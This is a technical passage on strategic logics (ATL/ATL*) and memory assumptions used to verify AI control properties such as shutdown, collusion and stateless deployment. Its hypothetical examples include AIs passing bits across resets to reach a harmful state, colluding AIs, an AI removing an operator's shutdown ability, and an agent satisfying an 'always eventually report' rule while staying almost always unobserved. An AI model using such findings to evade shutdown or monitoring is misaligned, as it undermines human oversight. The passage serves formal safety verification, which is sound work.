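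Agent 3, the opponent, first picks a place on the tape by deciding where play stops as it moves from the left border to cell 1, the separator between cells 1 and 2, cell 2, and so on. From then on, the game's state records only what is at that place. Agents 1 and 2 have to act correctly for the place at every step, but neither knows exactly where it is. Agent 1 gets a signal each time play reaches a new cell, and agent 2 gets one each time play reaches a new separator. By counting signals, agent 1 can narrow the place down to a cell or the separator to its right. Agent 2 can narrow it down to a separator or the cell to its right, or, if it has had no signal, to the left border or cell 1.

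These overlapping confusions carry information along the tape. Suppose M is in state q with its head at cell 2, and its rules require it to write a new symbol, switch to state q′ and move right.

1. If play is at cell 2, *ok* stays true only if agent 1 announces "q to q′, right". The cell then takes the new symbol.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell cell 2 from the separator to its right, so a uniform strategy makes the same announcement there. The separator's state records it.
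3. At the separator, *ok* now stays true only if agent 2 repeats the announcement.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell this separator from cell 3, so it makes the announcement there too, and cell 3 records that the head has arrived in state q′.

Everywhere else both agents must stay idle, and for a move to the left they swap roles. Any wrong action leads to an error state in which *ok* is false. Two moves of the game thus reproduce one step of M. The game has finitely many states but can represent a tape of any length, because each cell corresponds to a different possible play.

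If M halts, eventually no announcement keeps *ok* true at the head's cell, and every joint strategy fails in some play. If M runs forever, each agent can work out M's computation up to the current step and announce whatever it requires. This strategy is *primitive recursive*, meaning a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a winning strategy exists. The paper traces the difficulty to the way the two observation relations interlock. According to Bulling and colleagues, a version of the proof works even if the agents take turns instead of moving simultaneously.

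Undecidability also depends on play that can go on without limit. To check whether the agents can keep *ok* true for n moves, a program can list all histories up to that length and try every strategy. In the Turing-machine game, this amounts to running M for roughly n/2 steps. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and report that existing verification systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. For tasks of that size, an algorithm exists for checking iR, though it takes a lot of computation, and the problem is harder for deployments with no fixed end.

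Searching ever longer horizons settles the unlimited question only if some strategy guarantees F bad. Any such strategy does so within some fixed number of steps, so the search will eventually find it. If there is no such strategy, the search never ends. For two or more colluding AIs, the search can therefore show that such a strategy exists, but it can't provide the proof of safety that made perfect recall attractive.

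### What stays decidable

The Turing-machine game requires two agents that must coordinate while seeing different things. Bulling and colleagues report that when a coalition has only one member, model checking under iR is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

The method replaces the AI's history with the set B of states that it considers possible. After the AI plays x and observes o, the new set is

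B′ = {q′ : some q in B leads to q′ when a plays x and the others play anything, and a observes o at q′}.

The AI always knows its own current set, so the game on these sets has perfect information, and the marking procedure for Ir and IR applies. If the AI cannot see whether its goal has been reached, the program also stores one bit with each state to record this.

In the two-episode model, play from s begins with the set {s}, and either action leads to {q1}. From there, x leads to {q2} and y to {stop}. From {q2}, y leads to {bad}. Marking backwards from {bad}, we reach {q2}, {q1} and {s}, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is true at s. For subjective ability at q1, the first set is instead {q1, q2}, since the AI cannot tell which of the two states it is in. Either action may then lead to {stop}, so the set stays unmarked and the formula is false.

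A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, which is 31 for the two-episode model and over a million for a model with 20 states. The number that can arise in play is often much smaller, and it is five when play starts from s. The method also shows that a single AI gains nothing by remembering more than its current set, so a finite memory is always enough for one agent.

Groups whose members share everything they see are just as tractable, because they act like one agent. Two states look alike to such a group only if they look alike to every member, a standard known as *distributed knowledge*. The members have to pool their observations throughout the play. Bulling and colleagues point out that the problem stays undecidable if they pool their knowledge only to judge the starting position and then each act on their own observations.

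Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*, found a less demanding condition. An outsider that reveals something to one member of the coalition during play must reveal it to all of them. Members may still hide things from one another, and they may start with different information. In the Turing-machine game, a chain of histories links the left border to the far end of the tape, and each neighbouring pair in the chain is indistinguishable to only one of the two agents. The condition breaks such chains. If two histories in a chain start in the same state and follow the same joint strategy, no member can tell them apart. A program therefore needs to store only the first and latest states of each possible history and a bit for the goal.

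Under this condition, model checking is complete for 2-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. One of the two exponentials arises because the input describes the system by variables and update rules instead of listing its states.

Belardinelli and colleagues apply their method to a case of collusion. In a distance-bounding protocol, a device proves to a verifier its identity and that it is nearby. A dishonest device that is far away can give its secret responses for one session to an accomplice near the verifier. The fraud works if the accomplice passes as the device in that session but cannot do so later. They note that a memoryless method could also handle this example, but only if the modeller first wrote the agents' memory into the states. A defender of ir likewise writes an AI's context into the states.

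The conservative check is therefore always possible in principle for a single AI. Several colluding AIs may fall outside all the decidable cases if each sees a different part of the system and they cannot share everything they see. The survey's point about hidden reasoning matters here because it gives a reason to expect their observations to differ.

A modeller can still get a cautious answer by treating the colluders as one agent that sees whatever any of them sees. This agent can imitate every joint strategy of the separate AIs, so if it cannot force *bad*, neither can they. But this approach can greatly overstate their power. In the Turing-machine game, an agent with both sets of signals always knows its place on the tape. It can make the opening announcement at the left border, where the rules require it, and stay idle in cell 1. The head then never appears on the tape, and *ok* stays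 true forever, even if M halts.

### Forgetting in nested formulas

The requirement that the humans can always shut the system down, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off, nests one strategic operator inside another. The standard iR semantics restarts the agent's memory at the inner operator, which can change whether the requirement holds.

In the shutdown game, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off is true at the start, since the operator watches the AI choose a machine and can remember which it was. Every play then passes through a state with a blank display, where the standard semantics evaluates ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off as if the play began there, without the operator's memory of the AI's choice. No single choice works for both machines, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off is false there. This makes ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off false at the start and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off true. Under this semantics, the operator can shut the system down whatever the AI does, yet the AI can take this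 ability away. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici derive the same two results for the shell game in *ATL∗ With Truly Perfect Recall*, and compare the effect to first-order logic, where an inner quantifier rebinds a variable and cancels its earlier value.

In the alternative semantics, *truly perfect recall*, observations carry over into the inner formula. For subjective ability, the inner strategy must succeed after every history that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The operator who reaches the blank display still knows which machine the AI chose, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off is true and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off is false.

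The change makes no difference under perfect information, and Bulling and colleagues prove that it makes none for objective ability either. In the shutdown game, the objective reading makes ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off true even under the standard semantics, because some choice at the blank display happens to be right. The objective reading is too weak for a claim about human control, since an operator who has to guess would count as able to shut the system down.

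Under subjective ability, the standard semantics also breaks a principle that anyone writing safety requirements would probably take for granted: if an agent can keep p true forever, it can still do so in at least one possible next state. Truly perfect recall guarantees this in every model, but the principle can fail under the standard semantics because after one step the agent may no longer know where it came from.

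Even truly perfect recall leaves out the agent's actions, because a history lists only states. If two actions lead to states that look the same to the agent, it does not know at the inner operator which action it took. A language model's transcript contains its own earlier outputs, so a modeller should include the last action in the state and let the AI observe it.

The agent is also free to drop its earlier plan at the inner strategic operator. Bulling and colleagues find this paradoxical in the case of Alice, who can keep the ability to eat her cake forever, but only by never eating it. This is the right reading for shutdown, because human operators should be able to keep the option open without using it. If the semantics bound them to their first plan, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off would be true only if that plan itself ended in shutdown.

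Checking a formula takes longer when agents remember the past across operators. Under the standard semantics, a program can label states from the innermost formula outwards, so nested formulas for single agents stay within EXPTIME. With truly perfect recall, the inner formula may be true at a state after one history and false at the same state after another, so the program has to track what the agent knows at each level. For single agents and formulas with k nested strategic operators, the time grows as a tower of k exponentials, so checking ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off takes doubly exponential time. For larger coalitions, the problem is undecidable under both semantics.

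The conservative argument also does not extend to formulas about the abilities of both the AI and its operator. To show that the AI cannot remove the operator's ability to switch it off, we would have to prove ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off. More memory for the AI makes this formula harder to satisfy, and more memory for the operator makes it easier. Since iR gives both of them more memory, a proof under iR does not guarantee that the claim holds for an operator who forgets.

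## The case for counting the AI's memory

The labels r and R give an agent either no memory or perfect recall, so they cannot express the cautious assumption that the AI has ample memory and its operator has little. We can express it by specifying, as a number, how much each agent can remember. We can then check a formula at those amounts and find out how much more memory would change the result.

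### Strategies run by a finite machine

Vester makes memory countable by having a finite machine play the strategy. The machine has k memory values, one of which is the starting value, and two rules. Given the current memory value m and the agent's current observation o, rule G selects an action G(m, o) and rule T selects the next memory value T(m, o). If the agent observes o₀, o₁, o₂ and so on, then m₀ is the starting value and, at each step i,

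the agent plays G(mᵢ, oᵢ), and mᵢ₊₁ = T(mᵢ, oᵢ).

A strategy that such a machine can carry out is a *k-memory strategy*. With k = 1 the memory value never changes, so the action depends only on the observation and the strategy is memoryless. With b bits of storage, k = 2ᵇ. Under imperfect information, Vester writes iFₖ for the semantics in which each coalition member uses a k-memory strategy, and iF for the semantics in which members may use any finite amount of memory.

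His waiting game shows that one extra memory value can determine whether a player can achieve a goal. The player can wait or go, and makes p true only by waiting exactly k times and then going. The opening state looks different to the player from the others, which all look the same.

A machine with values 0 to k − 1 can win. It waits at the opening state and keeps the value 0. In each later round it waits and adds 1, until the value reaches k − 1, and then it goes. A machine with only k − 1 values cannot win. After the opening it receives the same observation every round, so each memory value determines the next one. Over k such rounds, some value must occur twice, and from then on the machine repeats itself. Its action in the last round is therefore one it already took in an earlier round, so it either goes too early or is still waiting when it should go.

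For k = 2 this is essentially the two-episode model, with x for waiting and y for going. In this case the AI needs two memory values, or one bit. Longer delays need few extra bits. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 waits, and twenty for more than a million. An AI that can keep a few bytes could therefore wait a very long time before acting.

For formulas with one strategic operator, Vester works out when extra memory makes more of them true:

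| | Perfect information | Imperfect information |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | memory never helps | every extra value can help, and perfect recall can beat every finite memory |
| ATL* | every extra value can help, but some finite memory always does as well as perfect recall | every extra value can help, and perfect recall can beat every finite memory |

An agent can always leave an extra memory value unused, so a formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ of this kind that is true with k memory values is also true with k + 1. If any finite memory makes the formula true, the smallest such k is its threshold. For a harmful goal, this threshold works as a safety margin. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F *bad* has threshold 2 in the two-episode model at s, and threshold k in the waiting game if we replace p by *bad*. Its negation, "the AI cannot force *bad*", is true below the threshold and false from there on.

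### Remembering the latest events or choosing what to store

Vester mentions a logic by Ågotnes and Walther in which agents remember only the last m states, whereas his finite machines can also keep selected information from earlier states. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same comparison and finds finite machines strictly more general. A machine can implement any strategy based on the last m observations by storing them, but some machines implement strategies that no fixed number of recent observations can support.

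Suppose an agent sees a red or green light, then a blank screen for as long as its opponent likes, and finally a prompt to name the colour. A machine with one bit of memory can answer correctly by storing the colour and ignoring the blank screens. An agent that remembers only the last m observations fails whenever the opponent shows at least m blank screens, however large m is. In the waiting game, such an agent must remember the last k observations to wait k times, so it needs 1,024 observations for 1,024 waits, while a machine needs ten bits.

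A language model whose oldest text drops out of the context window is close to a "last m" agent. If it summarises the old text before losing it, it selects what to store, so a modeller who knows only the length of the window may underestimate how far back the model's memory reaches.

### What a bound does to the cost of checking

Checking ATL under iFₖ is Δ2P-complete, and checking ATL* is PSPACE-complete, the same as for memoryless strategies. The procedure is also nearly the same, except that the program guesses a machine for each coalition member instead of one action per observation. It then pairs every game state with the members' current memory values, which gives at most n·kʳ combinations for n states and r members, and checks the goal on all the remaining paths.

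Vester's result assumes that the input gives k in unary, as a string of k symbols. This is reasonable when k is small, but a memory of b bits has 2ᵇ values, which take 2ᵇ symbols to write, so the result is of little use for an agent with a thousand bits. Even a small memory greatly enlarges the search. With c observations and d actions, a machine specifies an action and a next memory value for each of the k·c combinations of memory value and observation, so there are (d·k)^(k·c) possible machines. In the two-episode model, the AI has 16 memoryless strategies and, with one bit of memory, 65,536 possible machines.

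If we require only that memory be finite, we lose decidability again. Vester proves that no algorithm can check every ATL formula under iF in games with three or more agents, and his proof also shows why perfect recall can beat every finite memory. Agents 1 and 2 have to recite the run of a Turing machine. Agent 3 decides when to give them a signal, and an agent that gets the signal after v rounds must recite the machine's vth configuration, meaning the contents of the tape, the position of the head and the internal state. Agent 3 can test them in three ways:

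- If both get the signal after the first round, both must recite the initial configuration.
- If both get it at the same later time, they must recite the same configuration.
- If agent 2 gets it one round after agent 1, agent 2's configuration must be the successor of agent 1's.

Neither agent knows which test it faces, so the tests together force both to recite the true run. If the run repeats a configuration, the agents need to remember only finitely many configurations and their place in the loop. If it never does, finite memory fails, because an agent's memory value at the signal fixes everything it recites afterwards. An agent with k memory values can therefore produce at most k different recitations. Agents with perfect recall still win by working out the run as they go. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine repeats a configuration, so none can decide whether the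 two agents have a finite-memory strategy.

A single AI avoids this problem because it only needs to remember the set of states it considers possible. So in a model with n states, a machine with 2ⁿ − 1 memory values can achieve whatever a perfect-recall strategy can, provided the ATL formula has one strategic operator and a goal the AI can observe. As k rises, the verdict for a single AI starts as the ir verdict, ends as the iR verdict, and changes at most once.

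### Memory as a register in the game

A modeller can also write the memory into the game and keep the memoryless semantics. Suppose agent a has a private register that holds one of k values. We change the game as follows:

1. Each new state is a pair (q, m) of an old state and a register value.
2. Agent a sees its usual observation of q, and it sees m. The other agents see only what they saw before.
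3. In each step, a chooses an ordinary action and the value to write. The action affects the world as before, and the written value replaces m.
4. The same propositions hold at (q, m) as at q.

A uniform memoryless strategy in the new game assigns an action and a value to write to each combination of observation and register value. Vester's rules G and T do exactly this. Every k-memory strategy in the old game is therefore a memoryless strategy in the new one and vice versa, and both produce the same paths once we ignore the register. With 1 as the starting value, it follows that

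⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true at q under iFₖ if and only if it is true at (q, 1) under ir,

for every goal γ without strategic operators. This holds for subjective ability as well, because a sees the register and so confuses (q, 1) only with states that have the same register value. Larger coalitions need one register per member, and the registers must be private, since a register that two members could read would let them communicate. The sizes can differ, so the modeller can give the AI a thousand values and the operator four.

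One bit is enough to change the verdict on the two-episode model. Starting at (s, 1), the AI can reach *bad* like this:

| State | Register | Action | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | x | 1 |
| q1 | 1 | x | 2 |
| q2 | 2 | y | 2 |

The AI cannot tell q1 from q2, but it can tell (q1, 1) from (q2, 2), so the strategy is uniform. If the reset between the two states also sets the register back to 1, the AI arrives at (q2, 1), which looks the same as (q1, 1), and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is false again. Whether the formula is true therefore depends on whether the bit survives the reset, not on how much the AI can store during an episode.

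The equivalence is useful in practice because existing tools can check the new game. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems*, uniform memoryless strategies are directly relevant to practical checkers such as MCMAS. A compact modelling language describes states by variables, so a register of b bits may add only b variables to the description while multiplying the number of states by 2ᵇ. The same paper corrects earlier results on the complexity of checking such compact descriptions, which Vester's bounds do not cover.

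Registers do not help with nested formulas under subjective ability. In the shutdown game, the operator can use one bit to record which machine the AI chose. But at the blank display, the operator's strategy must also work from the state in which the other machine is running and the register holds the same value, since the operator could have recorded the wrong machine. The inner ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off is therefore still false, even if the record is correct.

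### From histories to episodes

The standard way to encode all of an agent's memory in the state is a *tree unfolding*. Bulling and Jamroga turn each history of the original model into a state of its own. An action extends the history by one state, and the propositions true at a history are those true at its last state. Agents can tell apart the same histories as under iR. Since each state of the tree contains the whole past, an agent there gains nothing from extra memory. Bulling and Jamroga prove that an ATL* formula is true under perfect recall in the original model exactly when it is true for memoryless agents at the root of the tree. The equivalence holds for perfect information and, under imperfect information, for objective ability.

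Subjective ability is harder to handle because, under the standard perfect-recall semantics, an agent's memory restarts at inner operators. Bulling and Jamroga's example is a man at a shooting gallery who knows that a rubber duck is in one of two closed cells. He can shoot left, shoot right, or briefly open a cell to look. Under the standard semantics, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X shot is false at the start, because by the last operator he has forgotten what he learned by looking. If we unfold the model into one tree for each possible position of the duck and link the histories that look alike to him, he still knows where the duck is after looking, so the formula becomes true. Bulling and Jamroga fix this mismatch by attaching fresh trees wherever an inner operator could restart his memory.

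A stateless AI falls between the original model and its tree, since it remembers everything back to the latest reset. Below, we adapt the unfolding to it. This version does not come from the literature, but it differs from the standard construction only in that the state holds the transcript of the current episode instead of the full history.

1. Each new state is a pair (q, t), where q is the state of the world and t lists what the AI has observed since the latest reset, including its observation of q.
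2. The modeller marks some transitions as resets. On any other transition, the AI's new observation is added at the end of t.
3. On a reset, the new observation replaces the whole of t. The world moves to its next state as usual, so anything an earlier instance did to it remains.
4. The AI confuses two states exactly when their transcripts are equal. What the other agents see depends only on q, as do all actions and propositions.

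The strategies available to a stateless AI in this game are the uniform memoryless ones, which are functions from transcripts to actions. If every transition is a reset, the transcript t is just the current observation, as under ir. If there are no resets, t is everything the AI has observed, as under iR.

Whether the AI can reach *bad* in the two-episode model now depends on which transitions are marked as resets. It cannot if both s → q1 and q1 → q2 are resets, but it can if only q1 → q2 is.

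The new game is finite if the world has finitely many states and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. With 3 possible observations and up to 4 steps, where each step adds one observation, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 transcripts. Each world state can occur only with the 40 transcripts that end in its observation, so 10 world states give at most 400 pairs of world state and transcript. A model checker for ir can handle the new game even if several AIs collude, provided the state holds a transcript for each of them. The problem is therefore decidable for groups as well as for single AIs when episodes are bounded. Solving it can still take a lot of computation, because an AI with two actions has 2¹²⁰ strategies on 120 transcripts, or about 10³⁶. If the transcript also lists the AI's earlier actions, as a language model's does, the number of transcripts rises from 120 to 777.

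Transcripts also handle nested formulas better than registers do, because the AI cannot write a false transcript. If we keep only the pairs of state and transcript that can arise in play, an inner formula in the middle of an episode is evaluated using what the AI has seen since the reset, which amounts to perfect recall within an episode. Giving the operator a transcript in the same way makes ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off true in the shutdown game, since "machine 1, then a blank display" can occur only when machine 1 is running.

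We can model an AI that is not quite stateless by adding a register that resets do not erase. The state is then (q, t, m), where m is the register's content, and k is the number of different messages that one episode can pass to the next. At k = 1 the AI is stateless. With resets before both q1 and q2, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is false at k = 1 and true at k = 2. A developer who claims that an AI is stateless is claiming that k = 1, and the model shows how much larger k could be before the verdict changed. It does not determine which real channels act as such a register or how many different messages they can carry.

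### Short lists of rules

Even a memoryless strategy can be hard to follow if it prescribes a different action for each of a million observations. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, in *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, therefore limit how long a strategy's description may be. A *natural strategy* is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. For a ticket machine, the list might be:

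1. If you have no ticket and have selected nothing, select one.
2. If you have no ticket and have selected one, pay.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

The size of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, which is 10 here. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k γ means that A has a joint strategy of size at most k that guarantees γ. In strategies with recall, a condition is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a whole history, such as "safe at every step until now".

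Jamroga and colleagues prove that natural strategies with recall can do exactly what finite-memory machines can, sometimes with exponentially shorter descriptions. For example, the rule "press the button if the alarm sounded exactly 20 steps ago" is short, but a machine that follows it has to record which of the last 20 steps had an alarm, and this takes 2²⁰ memory values, over a million. A bound on rule length can therefore allow strategies that a bound on memory excludes.

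Under imperfect information, the conditions have to be about what the agent knows. *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) defines such rules and shows that they are automatically uniform. In one example, two robots have to catch the units that a machine drops on either of two belts. Robot 1 sees only its own position, and robot 2 sees only whether they are at the same belt. The smallest joint strategy that prevents all damage has size 5. Checking formulas about these strategies is Δ2P-complete for memoryless rules and can be done in polynomial space for rules with recall, even for coalitions, because limiting the length of the rules also limits the memory they can use.

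The paper's natural strategies are meant first for people, and then for artificial agents with little memory or computing power, such as simple robots and sensors. A large language model is a poor fit because it can follow long and intricate instructions. The AI's plan in the two-episode model is also very short: play x in the first fresh episode and y in the second. A stateless AI fails to carry it out because it doesn't know which episode it is in, and a limit on rule length does not capture this. Natural strategies are better suited to the operator. If ⟨⟨h⟩⟩^≤10 F off is true, the operator has a shutdown procedure short enough to fit on a small card. A proof of ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off under iR does not guarantee that the procedure is short.

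Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, object that such limits are usually arbitrary, since there is no clear reason why a recipe of 10 symbols is simple enough for buying a coffee but one of 11 is too complex. They propose asking whether a single program, running within a given complexity class such as polynomial time, achieves the goal in every one of a family of ever larger models. Under this approach, polynomial-time agents are strictly weaker than exponential-time ones, but model checking is undecidable even for severely restricted inputs. The objection applies less to counting what survives a reset, because that number describes an actual system, and engineers can try to measure or limit it. Where they cannot, the value of k at which the verdict changes is still informative, and reporting it doesn't require choosing a particular k as the limit.

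The number of possible rule lists grows exponentially with the size limit, so exhaustive search soon fails. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) have a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose a memoryless list. A model checker accepts or rejects the list, and after a rejection the language model can try again with feedback. They built a dataset of 4,211 games with formulas to check. On a test set of 1,411, they report 92% accuracy, with 41 false positives and 72 false negatives, after leaving out 51 cases in which the language model's output was cut off. An existing exhaustive tool took about 312 seconds for 12 states and timed out at 14, while the new tool took about 200 seconds for 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and a size limit of 100.

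The accuracy figure is uncertain because some of the 72 false negatives may be games with no strategy within the size limit. When the language model proposes nothing, the evaluation uses ordinary ATL, which ignores that limit, to decide whether the model missed a strategy. The accepted strategies are more dependable, since the model checker has verified each one. An analyst could use the method to look for a simple shutdown procedure or a simple attack, but failing to find an attack does not show that none exists unless ordinary ATL rules it out. The conditions in these lists refer directly to the true state of the game, so the method does not yet apply to an AI that cannot tell q1 from q2.

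## Which control properties change truth value

Some control properties have the same truth value under memoryless and perfect-recall strategies in every model. For others, the truth value changes only if the goal, or what the agents can see, has a particular structure.

### Properties that memory does not affect

A claim that an agent can bring something about in one step has the same truth value under memoryless and perfect-recall strategies. For example, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off means that the operator can have the system off at the next step. Only the first move matters, and the operator has nothing to recall at that point, so this holds for both objective and subjective ability. A developer who can rely on an emergency stop with immediate effect therefore doesn't need to assume anything about anyone's memory.

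The truth value is also the same under ir and iR if the stop has to be available at all times. In ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off, the outer coalition is empty, so nobody chooses a strategy and G ("always") covers every path from the current state. The formula therefore means that the operator can stop the system in one step from every reachable state.

Under perfect information, no formula of plain ATL changes. The marking procedure in the first section showed this for F. The general reason lies in three equivalences, which split a long-term goal into one move and the same goal at the next state:

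⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ

⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ

⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ))

Let Z be the set of states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ is true. By the second equivalence, φ holds throughout Z, and from every state in Z the coalition has a joint action that keeps play in Z. Z is the largest set with these properties, called the *greatest fixpoint*. A program can compute Z by starting with all states where φ holds and repeatedly deleting any state from which A cannot be sure of staying in the set. In each state that remains, A has an action that keeps play inside, and it can use the same action on every visit, so it needs no memory. For F and U, the solution is the smallest set that fits the equivalence, and the marking procedure finds it.

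Bulling and Jamroga use this to prove that Ir and IR agree even in infinite models. Both semantics satisfy the equivalences and agree about X, so they define the same largest and smallest sets. Nesting adds no difficulty, because Vester shows that if two kinds of memory give the same results for all formulas with one strategic operator at the front, they give the same results for the whole logic.

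Because of this result, an analyst can start by checking ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad under Ir. If the formula is false there, it is also false under ir and iR, because every uniform strategy, with or without recall, is also a perfect-information strategy. The analyst then does not have to specify what the AI sees or remembers. The check takes time polynomial in the size of the model and also works for groups of AIs. If the formula is true under Ir, the analyst does have to specify what the AI sees and remembers. This happens in the two-episode model, where an AI that can tell q1 from q2 can reach *bad*.

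### Goals that combine aims or fix a time

In ATL*, memory can matter even for agents with perfect information. *Alternating-time temporal logic with mean-payoff guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives the example of two warehouse robots that carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay. They have to serve both bays infinitely often, so their goal is GF left ∧ GF right.

At a staging state m, each robot picks a bay while other traffic either leaves the aisle clear or blocks it. If the robots pick the same bay and the aisle is clear, they complete a delivery there and return to m. Otherwise play moves to a recovery state c. The aisle is always clear at c, so the robots can complete a delivery by picking the same bay, and the traffic can only delay a delivery.

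The robots can serve one bay forever without memory, by always picking it. No memoryless joint strategy serves both, because such a strategy fixes one pair of choices at m and another at c:

- If the choices at m agree, the traffic can always leave the aisle clear. Play then never visits c, and the robots serve only the bay they pick at m.
- If the choices at m differ, every visit to m leads to c, where the fixed pair of choices serves at most one bay.

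One bit of memory is enough for the robots to record which bay they served last. At m and at c, they both pick the other bay until they have completed a delivery there. So ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(GF left ∧ GF right) is false under Ir and true under IR. The robots need memory even though they always know the exact state, because they have to act differently on different visits to the same state.

A goal with a fixed time has the same effect. In one version of Vester's waiting game, the player sees everything and p is true only immediately after the player goes. The player can make p true at the next step, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xp holds with or without memory. But ⟨⟨1⟩⟩XXp is false under Ir and true under IR, because the player has to wait once and then go from the same state. The closest formula in plain ATL, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xp, is true under both, because the second strategic operator lets the player adopt a new strategy after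 the first step.

Under perfect information, finite memory is enough for every ATL* goal, but Najib shows that it may not be enough if the strategy must also guarantee a long-run average. In Najib's example, an agent can stay in its current state or switch between two states, s and u, at every step. It must visit s infinitely often while maximizing the share of time it spends in u. We can think of s as reporting to a supervisor and u as working unobserved.

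| Memory | Best plan | Share of time in u |
|---|---|---|
| none | alternate between s and u | 1/2 |
| 2 values | stay in u for two steps per visit to s | 2/3 |
| k values | stay in u for k steps per visit to s | k/(k + 1) |
| perfect recall | stay in u for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on | 1, in the limit |

An agent with finite memory eventually repeats a cycle that must include s, so its share stays below 1 but can get arbitrarily close. For any target below 1, the verdict therefore changes at some finite k, and only a target of exactly 1 requires unlimited memory. The example also shows that requiring an AI to "always eventually" report is a weak requirement, since the AI can meet it while spending almost all its time unobserved.

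### Reachability and safety under imperfect information

When agents cannot identify the current state, memory can affect whether they can achieve even the simplest long-term goals. In the two-episode model, for example, the reachability property ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is false at s under ir but true under iR.

In Bulling and Jamroga's example for safety, an agent must do something exactly once. An absent-minded husband makes his wife angry if he does not kiss her in the morning, and suspicious if he kisses her more than once. The situation looks the same to him before and after the first kiss.

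An AI agent that has to pay an invoice, but sees no record of past payments, has the same problem:

| State | Next state after "pay" | Next state after "wait" | What the AI sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (unpaid) | q1 | overdue | an invoice |
| q1 (paid) | paid twice | q1 | an invoice |

Once play reaches *overdue* or *paid twice*, it stays there. Let *safe* be true at q0 and q1 only. Without memory, the AI must do the same thing whenever it sees the invoice. If it always pays, it pays twice, and if it always waits, the invoice becomes overdue. With recall, it can pay at the first step and wait from then on, which keeps play at q1 forever. Under objective ability, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G safe is therefore false at q0 under ir and true under iR.

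For subjective ability, the formula is false under both ir and iR, because an AI that starts at q0 cannot tell whether it is already at q1. If we add an opening state that the AI recognises, like s in the two-episode model, the formula is false there under ir and true under iR for both kinds of ability.

Both properties change truth value for the same reason. If the AI's choices alone determine the path, a memoryless strategy can follow a path if and only if the path never requires two different actions on the same observation. The path to *bad* requires x and then y on seeing a fresh episode, and the only safe path in the invoice example requires "pay" and then "wait" on seeing the invoice. For a reachability goal, only the part of the path before the goal has to meet this condition. To check whether a harmful plan depends on memory, an analyst can therefore list what the AI would see and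 do at each step and look for an observation that requires two different actions.

A visible record of past actions would remove the conflict in both examples. With such a record, a memoryless AI could pay the invoice once, but it could also trigger a component that an earlier instance had planted. A developer who adds these records to make a stateless AI more reliable may therefore give it a new harmful ability.

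With more agents, even a safety goal can require unlimited memory, as in Vester's game about the run of a Turing machine.

### Two laws that depend on recall

The examples so far concern particular models. A *valid* formula is true at every state of every model, so it expresses a general law about ability. Whether two laws that seem obvious are valid depends on the agents' memory.

By the first, an opening move and a follow-up plan add up to a single plan:

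⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp

The shooting gallery that Bulling and Jamroga use for the tree unfolding is also a counterexample for memoryless agents. Under subjective ability, the man's strategy has to work whichever cell the duck is in, and each cell closes again one step after he opens it.

Without memory, he has to do the same thing whenever the cells are closed. If his rule is to shoot left or to shoot right, he misses a duck on the other side. If his rule is to look, he never shoots. So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot is false at the start.

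However, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot is true. He first looks. Suppose he sees the duck on the left. In that state he has a successful memoryless strategy, "shoot left whenever the cells are closed". When the cells close, he no longer remembers where the duck is, but he doesn't need to because he chose the rule while he could still see the duck.

The nested formula is true only because it lets him adopt a new rule after looking. For a stateless AI, this would mean that someone changes its program or instructions between the two steps. If nobody does, only ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot describes what it can achieve. A memoryless agent might be able to complete each stage of a long procedure but not the whole procedure, so it is not enough to verify that the agent can always get from each stage to the next.

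With perfect recall, the law holds for subjective ability. By assumption, whatever the agent observes after the opening move, some follow-up strategy works from every state that fits that observation. The agent can remember the observation and use the matching strategy from then on. The converse can fail even with perfect recall, because the standard semantics restarts the agent's memory at the inner operator.

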